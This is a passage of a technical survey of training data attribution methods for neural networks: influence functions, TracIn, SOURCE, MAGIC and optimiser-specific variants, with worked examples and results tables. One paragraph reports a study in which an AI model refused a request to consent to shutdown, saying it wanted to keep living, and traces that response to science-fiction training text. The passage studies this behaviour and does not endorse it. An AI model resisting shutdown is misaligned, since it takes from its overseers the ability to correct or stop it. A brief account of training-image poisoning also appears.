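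| Number removed | Predicted fit | Actual fit | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The shift to 2.5 is too small because the formula holds the curvature at 1. Removing the number 10 also removes its quarter of the curvature, leaving 3/4 from the other three numbers, so the fit moves further. The exact shift is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which is −2 at $\epsilon = -1/4$. The formula keeps only the $6\epsilon$, which gives −1.5.

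The formula also introduces an error by treating the test loss as a straight line. At a fit of 4 the slope of the loss is 2, so the formula's shift of 1.5 gives a predicted fall of 3, to a loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The actual curve flattens as the fit decreases, and at 2.5 the loss has fallen by only 1.875. This error partly cancels the formula's underestimate of the shift, since the same slope over the true shift of 2 would have predicted a fall of 4.

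All four signs and the order are correct, which is mostly what an explanation needs. The strongest supporting example for the test point 2 is the number 1, not the identical 2, because 1 does more to offset the 10. With a thousand numbers, the error in the shift would be about a tenth of a percent. But the error can still be large in a large training set if one example contributes much of the curvature. The mislabelled fish of length 7 contributed 49 percent of it in the earlier example, and the formula predicts that removing this fish would move $\theta$ from 1.3 to 1.66, about half of the true move to 2. Cook's deletion formula for linear regression corrects this by dividing the shift by 1 − 0.49.

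### The experiments of 2017

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a model for which it should work, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They chose a test digit that the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on the loss for that digit. For each image, they retrained the model without it. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

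A harder test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits. The network still hadn't converged after 500,000 steps, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. It matters for later work that the network was very small, even by 2017 standards, and that "retraining" meant another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, not a fresh start.

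In the same paper, Koh and Liang found that training images of dogs helped the Inception network to recognise a fish. They concluded that Inception had picked up on the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the support vector machine matched images superficially. But only Inception's top layer was trained, so it was in effect a logistic regression on fixed features. Both models were convex, with a smooth curve replacing the corner in the support vector machine's loss. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about networks that learn all their layers.

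Koh and Liang also ran a causal test on the same Inception set-up. They used the gradients to alter a training image so as to raise the loss on a chosen test image, then retrained the top layer. Invisibly altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 correctly classified test images. Altering ten training images for each test image flipped 590.

Koh and Liang's best evidence that influence functions can explain predictions comes from hospital records. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted, after deleting 20 of the 24 young children from the training data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a child. But when they computed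 influence values for one misjudged child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### What the derivation assumes

Step 2 sets the gradient to zero, which is valid only if training has reached a minimum. People usually stop sooner, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If they then continue training without one example, much of the change in the network comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example.

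Step 4 also requires the Hessian to be invertible. A network with more parameters than training examples normally has directions in which the training loss is flat, so the curvature is zero and the division fails. If training stopped partway, some curvatures may be negative, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the response to a unit gradient hardly changes where the curvature is 1, but drops from 1,000 to 91 where the curvature is 0.001. Damping therefore changes the answer most in the flattest directions, where the response would otherwise be largest.

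Influence functions can also be wrong because they use a derivative to estimate the effect of removing an example. Removing one example in 50,000 is a small change, but a network's loss can curve so sharply that the linear estimate fails even for a change that small. Removing a group of examples makes the problem worse.

Checking the influence function formula against retraining assumes that the retrained model ends up near the original. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, but a deep network has many solutions with nearly the same loss, and retraining from scratch can lead to any of them.

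### Fragile in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested these concerns on real networks, starting with an iris flower classifier small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.508. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too, as the loss's maximum curvature increased. An approximate inverse Hessian did only slightly worse than the exact one, so approximation error wasn't the main problem.

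On larger networks they chose two test images per network, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each they took the 40 most influential training images and compared the predicted effects with those of further training without the image. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
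|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from a single test image, so the individual cells are not very reliable, but the decline down the columns is clear. The small CNN is the kind of network that Koh and Liang had used, and their result held up there, although the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. This variation is a problem for explaining individual predictions, because a user can't tell whether the correlation is high or low for the prediction they are asking about.

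On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, both correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted their own reference as much as the formula. When they trained the original model for two more epochs on *all* the data, accuracy barely moved, but the loss at one of the two test points fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image in a million would be negligible by comparison. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, saying the reason for the failure remained unclear, and studied the metrics and procedures used for validation.

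### A different question

The most influential reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They split the distance between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts:

1. The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the current parameters.
2. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
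3. The *non-convergence gap* is the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
4. *Linearization error* comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line, as in the example of the four numbers.
5. *Solver error* comes from inverting the Hessian only roughly.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts by how far it changed the network's outputs, for image classifiers, regressions, an autoencoder and a small language model. The first three parts dominated except in logistic regression, where all five were small. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They call only these two "error", because the other three are differences between exact answers to different questions.

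The question that remains after setting aside the first three gaps has the forbidding name of *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not, and let $h(\theta, x_i)$ be the network's output for training input $x_i$. The PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i), h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

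with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for a removal. The *Bregman divergence* $D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$ measures how far the new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$. For the squared loss it is simply $\tfrac12(y - y^s)^2$. So the first term replaces the training labels with the model's own predictions and penalises any departure from them, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In short, it is influence under a constraint on the predictions: how would this model change if it had to give up one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible?

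Suppose training on the four numbers stopped early, at a fit of 5. Full retraining without the 10 ends at 2, a shift of 3, but finishing the training on all four numbers would account for 1 of that shift. With $\lambda = 0$, the PBRF minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2 - \tfrac18(\theta-10)^2$ and gives 3.33. The influence formula gives 3.75, which is fairly close. With $\lambda = 1$, the two are closer still, at 4.29 and 4.38, but both are further from the retrained fit of 2. Bae and colleagues observed the same tradeoff in a real network, where more damping reduced the linearization error but widened the proximity gap.

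They then removed random training examples from the handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three references by Spearman correlation:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
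| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Except for LeNet's 0.12, every correlation in the first column is lower than any in the table from Basu and colleagues, who picked the most influential examples. A random example has almost no effect, so noise between training runs is probably a large part of why those correlations are near zero.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining, which people had assumed they measured. They add that some uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require knowing the effect of retraining. Their finding also gives developers a fixed target against which to improve their solvers.

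This is a weaker defence of influence functions as explanations, because the new target is very close to the formula by construction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is the exact influence for the PBRF, so a high correlation between the two mostly confirms that the network is roughly linear nearby and that the solver works. It does not show that the PBRF is worth knowing. Unlike averages over retrained networks, the PBRF concerns the particular network that made the prediction, but its constraint protects whatever that network has already learned. If a few mislabelled photographs had shaped an early layer and thousands of other predictions had come to depend on that layer, the PBRF would leave most of the damage in place and show a small effect, even though a model that never saw the photographs might have been very different.

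### Inverting the Hessian without writing it down

Inverting a Hessian for $p$ parameters takes time proportional to $p^3$. Every practical method avoids this by computing only the product $H^{-1}v$ for one vector $v$. If $v$ is the gradient at the test point, one product is enough for all the training examples, because each attribution value is the inner product of $H^{-1}v$ with one training gradient.

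Most implementations also replace $H$ with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's output as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ is always invertible. $G$ is also the matrix that results from repeating the five-step derivation for the PBRF.

Iterative solvers rely on the fact that a product $Hu$ costs about as much as a gradient, even though $H$ itself is out of reach. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang preferred for large datasets, starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

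$$r_j = v + (I - H) r_{j-1},$$

estimating $H$ from a fresh random sample of training examples each time. With a single curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches the right answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01 the right answer is 100, and after a hundred steps the sequence has only got to about 64. Stopping early therefore understates the flat directions, much as extra damping would. Accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the whole procedure has to start again for the next test point.

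The alternative is to fit an approximate $G$ once, in a form that is easy to invert. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, K-FAC, uses the structure of a network layer. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation $a$ coming in and the gradient $s$ at the layer's output, so the layer's curvature is an average over products of both. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $s$ are independent, and that different layers are too. It can then store one matrix for the inputs, $A$, and one for the outputs, $S$:

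$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so only $A$ and $S$ need to be inverted. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each, while the full matrix has a trillion.

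K-FAC's assumption that $a$ and $s$ are independent is a strong one. For a single weight where $a$ and $s$ are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest, the average squared gradient is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$, which are both 2, and gets 4. The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, so it would get 8 here. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured value.

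### Language models of up to 52 billion parameters

EK-FAC made it possible to use influence functions on large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously analysed this way had 300 million. They measured influence on the log probability of a response given its prompt, and used only the multilayer perceptron layers in the calculation, ignoring attention.

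The influence estimates were validated against the PBRF rather than retraining. On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, with several test points, took a fraction of the running time. Both were more accurate than a plain inner product of gradients. For the language model, the sequences that the plain inner product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the prompt.

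Calculating the training gradient of every sequence in the corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried narrowing the candidates to 10,000 with keyword search, which took little compute but missed any sequence that shared no words with the prompt. They did better by processing many prompts together, so that they could reuse each training gradient for all of them, and scanning a sample of at least 10 million sequences. The sample may well have missed the most influential sequence in the corpus.

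In one prompt, a user told an AI assistant that the experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused and said it wanted to go on living. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. These two sequences shared hardly any words with the response. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes across many prompts as models grew. They also found that influence fell to nearly zero when a training sequence had the key phrases in reverse order.

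These results give little hope of explaining a response with a handful of examples. An influence of 1 means that an extra copy of the sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. No sequence reached 1, and few passed 0.1, across the eight prompts whose distributions the paper plots. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence. That is a high concentration, but 1 percent of 10 million is still 100,000 sequences. The Hal scene is better evidence that this kind of text influenced the response than that the scene itself caused it.

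Grosse and colleagues also filtered most of the lists they showed, leaving out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant, but the researchers said they didn't know whether such sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or a real pattern. Filtering is a sensible way to study generalisation, but it makes the lists look somewhat more convincing than the method's raw output. Most of the responses came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the analysis used smaller pretrained models. Grosse and colleagues also expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures what people want to know about training.

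### Better inverses, and harder tests

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better attributions in a controlled classification task. The theory behind the formula didn't guarantee this, because it doesn't hold for deep networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) pursues the same idea, and also describes improving attribution values by averaging them over models trained with different random seeds.

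Leaving out attention, as Grosse and colleagues did, moderately lowers accuracy. For a small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.612 for EK-FAC on all of the about 1.6 million parameters analyzed and 0.523 without attention. A rival method based on the largest eigenvalues did poorly and required roughly 120 times as much computation per pair of examples.

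Another line of work avoids inverting the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues that a deep network's Hessian isn't invertible, and instead randomly samples parameters around the trained ones. It matched the best classical methods and scaled better with model size, and its advantage was greatest when there were only a few test points to explain. None of these methods removes the second bottleneck, which is the need to store or recompute a gradient for every training example, as *LoRIF* (2026) notes.

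A better inverse does not solve the problem of duplicates either. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that choosing the examples with the highest individual values counts near-duplicates several times.

Influence functions have performed worse in tests against real retraining than in tests against the PBRF. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the remedy.

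In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether influential examples contain what the model needed to learn. They removed every sentence with some property, such as a reflexive pronoun, from a training corpus. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and one on the reduced corpus, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. A test item, such as "The boy hurt himself" versus "The boy hurt herself", counted only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the reduced model did not, which ties the preference to the removed sentences. Then they checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. They did the same for facts, such as which city is Poland's capital.

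The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the target property. How often depended on the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method. The eigenvalue correction brought no clear gain over K-FAC. This seems to conflict with Hong's finding, although Hong studied a small classifier and Sindlinger and colleagues worked with compressed gradients. In earlier work on facts, which they review, influence methods also often failed to rank the relevant text highly. With EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared in the top 500 only 30 to 55 percent of the time, and a keyword search was better than one influence method at finding text that states the fact.

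A missing property doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, because a model can learn a rule from sentences that never show it directly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) used influence functions to find such sentences and tested the method by training 270 models, each with a different group of data removed. Removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random. So the rankings give causal information about groups of sentences, at least in a model with 67 million parameters. But the paper warns that the influence values don't predict the size of the effect of retraining and may miss groups of redundant sentences.

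All of these methods analyze the network only after training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes an alternative that differentiates through the training run and computes the influence exactly if every step is smooth.

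## Tracing an example's effect through the training run

Influence functions assume a minimum that real networks seldom reach, and they treat the training set as unordered. But training uses the examples in a particular order and at a particular *learning rate* (the step size). The order and learning rate can change or even reverse an example's effect on the model.

One pass over the five fish photographs shows this. The model starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes one step per photograph, with a learning rate of 0.01. The last two columns give the predicted weight for the test fish of length 1.5.

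| Position of the mislabelled photograph | Final $\theta$ | Prediction | Prediction if training skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| first | 1.02 | 1.54 | 1.30 |

At the start of training, the model predicts a weight of zero for every fish, so even a label of 4 increases $\theta$. By the end, it predicts about 6 for the mislabelled fish, so the same label decreases $\theta$. An influence function computed at the minimum would give this photograph the same value at both points in training.

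Training in stages adds another difficulty. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that learns from one dataset and then from a second. Influence functions can't separate the two stages, and pooling the data doesn't help because the formula then assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the network may have partly forgotten the first.

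### Leaving an example out of one step

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines an example's effect by comparing the actual training run with a hypothetical second run. The second run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves the example $z$ out of every batch that contains it. The difference between the two runs' parameters is the *SGD-influence* of $z$. Because both runs share the same random choices, this difference is free of the run-to-run noise that affects ordinary leave-one-out retraining, and it measures the effect of $z$ on the particular network that made the prediction.

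Nobody wants to run this second training for every example, so Hara and colleagues estimate its result. Suppose $z$ appears once, at step $s$, in a batch of $b$ examples:

1. Skipping $z$ removes its part of the update. The second run's parameters now differ from the original's by $\delta = \frac{\eta_s}{b} \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$, where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at that step.
2. At each later step $k$, both runs use the same batch but compute its gradient at slightly different parameters. For a small $\delta$, the two gradients differ by about $H_k \delta$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch.
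3. Each run subtracts $\eta_k$ times its own gradient, so the difference becomes $(I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta$.
4. Repeating this until the last of $T$ steps gives

$$\delta_T \approx (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1}) \, \frac{\eta_s}{b} \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

The inner product of $\delta_T$ with the gradient at the test point then estimates how much the test loss would change. If $z$ appears in several epochs (passes over the data), Hara and colleagues add up the effects of each step that used it.

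The product in front determines how much of the original nudge remains. With a learning rate of 0.5 and curvature 1, each later step halves the nudge, leaving one eighth after three steps. With curvature 0.01, 98.5 percent is left. If the curvature is −1, which is possible in a network partway through training, the nudge grows to 3.4 times its size. In the fish model, the mislabelled photograph moves $\theta$ by 0.28 when it comes first, and the four photographs after it multiply this by 0.99, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.75. The result, 0.16, is exactly the difference between the two runs, because a squared loss has constant curvature and so step 2 involves no approximation.

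Calculating the product separately for each training example would take far too long. Hara and colleagues instead start with the gradient at the test point and carry it backwards through the run, multiplying it by one factor $(I - \eta_k H_k)$ at a time. At each step, they take its inner product with the gradient of each example in that step's batch. One backward pass gives attribution values for the whole training set, using only Hessian-vector products.

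The pass can require a lot of storage because it uses the parameters from every step. For a model with 152 million parameters trained for 91,553 steps, as in one of the runs in *MathaMAGICal*, the parameters alone would take up about 56 terabytes. Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch, which *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) describes as storage friendly. This worked about as well as retracing the whole run for finding harmful training images to remove, but it is less suitable for explanation because it omits whatever the model learned from an example in earlier epochs.

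To test the full method, Hara and colleagues trained on 200 examples at a time, then retrained without each one in turn to measure its true effect. On handwritten ones and sevens, the estimated and true effects on validation loss had a Kendall's tau of 0.95 for logistic regression, compared with 0.70 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, the values were 0.45 and 0.27. The comparison favours SGD-influence because it is designed to estimate this effect. But 0.45 is not high for such a small network, whose training steps were no longer exactly linear.

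### TracIn

A simpler way to use the training run is to track the test loss during it. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) define an example's ideal influence as the total fall in test loss over the steps that used that example, so examples that lowered the loss get positive values. If every step uses one example, the values for the whole training set add up exactly to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training.

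Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. Hammoudeh and Lowd accordingly call the assumptions behind the ideal version unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues get round this with a first-order approximation, in which each example's share is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient and the test gradient, divided by the batch size. Their practical method, TracIn, evaluates this only at a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_C$:

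$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i)^\top \nabla L(z_t, \theta_i).$$

TracIn's formula has no Hessian, so it counts the full effect of an early step even if later training would have erased seven eighths of it. For example, when the mislabelled fish comes first, its step lowers the loss at the test point (with the correct weight of 3) from 4.50 to 3.33, an ideal influence of 1.17. Skipping that step would have raised the final loss by only 0.38, because training on the other photographs would have made up most of the difference.

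Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Pruthi and colleagues state that TracIn explains how the loss changed between the start and end of training. They prefer it to leave-one-out effects when the data contain copies, because TracIn can credit each copy. This is reasonable as a history of the run, but a high TracIn value is not evidence that the final prediction would have been different without the example.

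Using checkpoints also discards the order of the training examples. The formula uses the same checkpoints for every example, whether the example came just before a checkpoint or long before. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an improvement in a sense, because the order would be different in another run. But for someone asking about one particular network, losing the order removes part of the reason to trace its training run.

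The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. The researchers changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-56, and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50 percent for influence functions and for Yeh and colleagues' method. All three methods used only the network's last layer in this test. The test shows that TracIn finds examples the model had trouble fitting, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether TracIn can explain a prediction on new data.

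Different checkpoints also revealed different mislabelled images. Among those ranked in the top tenth, deer and frogs were more common at the 30th checkpoint and trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints saved after training has converged add little because the gradients are tiny by then.

### SOURCE, between the two

SOURCE, the method that Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed, keeps the decay but needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The long product then becomes a geometric series. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, an example's gradient in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ gets multiplied by

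$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, which is what the inverse Hessian in an influence function would give. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, the total length of the steps, as in TracIn. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the multipliers are:

| Curvature | Influence function | SOURCE | No decay, as in TracIn |
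|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 10 |

The bottom row shows where influence functions are most wrong on an unfinished run. Training could eventually produce a very large shift along a direction this flat, but a hundred steps are far too few. Adding a damping constant of $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ to every curvature, 0.1 in this case, gives nearly the same multipliers as the formula. The constant, which people usually choose by hand, can therefore be interpreted as reflecting how long the model trained.

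SOURCE multiplies the result by $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ for each later segment. This lets it attribute a prediction to data from an earlier stage of training.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. With checkpoints from a single run, it had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than the other methods in nearly every comparison. Its advantage was clearest in settings where influence functions would be expected to do poorly. On clothing images with 30 percent of the labels changed and only three epochs of training, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well on digits and pictures from the first of two training stages. In another test, they removed the images each method ranked highest for a test point and retrained the model. Removing the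 images ranked highest by SOURCE caused misclassification more often. This result is more relevant to explanation because it tests the selected examples themselves.

However, all the methods' correlations dropped sharply when the subsets left out just one training example. SOURCE also estimates an average over possible batch orders, because Bae and colleagues considered the effect on any single run noisy and idiosyncratic. It therefore accounts for how long and how fast the model trained, but not for when a given photograph came up in training.

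### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative instead of using these approximations. They give each training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss throughout training. The final test loss depends only on these weights if the starting parameters, batch order and all other random choices are fixed. Its gradient, which they call a *metagradient*, measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each example's weight. Setting a weight to 0 removes the example, so the predicted change in test loss from removing it is minus its entry in the metagradient.

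The calculation is again a backward pass, but it goes through the actual update rule, including the running averages that an optimiser keeps between steps. To keep storage manageable, the algorithm saves only a few states at a time and recomputes the others when needed by repeating parts of the training. The number of states in memory grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. With 1 percent removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, while those of the other two methods, TRAK and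 EK-FAC, had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

These are by far the best figures for any method discussed so far. Part of the gap arises because retraining with a fixed seed measures effects on one specific network, and TRAK and EK-FAC don't use that network's training path. Accuracy also falls as the removed share grows towards 20 percent, because the metagradient gives only a linear approximation. The removed subsets were random, so even an LDS this high is weaker evidence about the examples ranked highest for any one prediction.

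For one test point, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC requires another pass through the run for each further test point, while the other methods need little extra compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients for many test points together by arranging them as the rows of one matrix. For now, MAGIC suits somebody who has one important prediction to explain and enough compute to train the model several times.

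It also requires *smooth* training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the result. Standard training often isn't smooth, in which case the slope at the examples' current weights poorly predicts the effect of removing one. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust their training recipes, for example by adding a small constant under the square root in the Adam optimiser. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps get no attribution values. Unless the developers plan for attribution before training, the explanation concerns a model somewhat different from the one in use.

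### The wrong optimiser

Most of the methods that need less compute assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train large models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

An example can affect AdamW and plain gradient descent differently from the first step. At that step, AdamW's two averages contain only one gradient, so dividing one by the root of the other leaves only the gradient's sign. If skipping an example changes the batch gradient for some parameter from 0.5 to 0.4, plain gradient descent takes a shorter step, while AdamW takes the same step. Skipping the example still changes AdamW's averages, which affect later steps. A formula for gradient descent omits this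 delayed effect.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derive the formula again for AdamW. Instead of following only the difference in parameters between the two runs, their *AdamW-influence* follows the differences in both running averages as well, which triples the computation per step. They compared it with SGD-influence by actually leaving examples out of a single update and finishing the training. These are the Spearman correlations with the true effects:

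| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

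A control experiment confirms that performance depends on matching the influence method to the optimiser. When the small network was trained with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

A user who applies the formula for the wrong optimiser could get a poor explanation from a sound method. But correcting the formula is not enough. At a learning rate of 0.001, which is ordinary for a small network, a correlation of 0.205 is too low to trust the order in which examples are ranked.

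### Why high learning rates and long runs defeat the estimate

Most of the remaining error comes from step 2 of the derivation, which assumes that the loss has the same curvature in both runs. The curvature may differ once the runs' parameters have drifted apart. Suppose it is −1 in some direction for the original run and −1.2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the true difference by 1.12, but the estimate uses 1.10. The estimate is too small by a factor of 1.2 after ten steps and by a factor of 6 after a hundred. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is only 1.2 after a hundred steps. Where the curvature is positive and the steps are small, the difference and the error both shrink.

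The experiments by Deng and colleagues fit this account. When they doubled the amount of text for GPT-2, and with it the number of steps, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest. In their tests on digits, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates for examples from the last few steps. Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the error for networks, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for longer runs.

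Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each example's attribution value that requires no retraining. On two small digit networks, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. If this holds for larger models, an explanation could mark the attribution values that are probably unreliable, which none of the methods above does.

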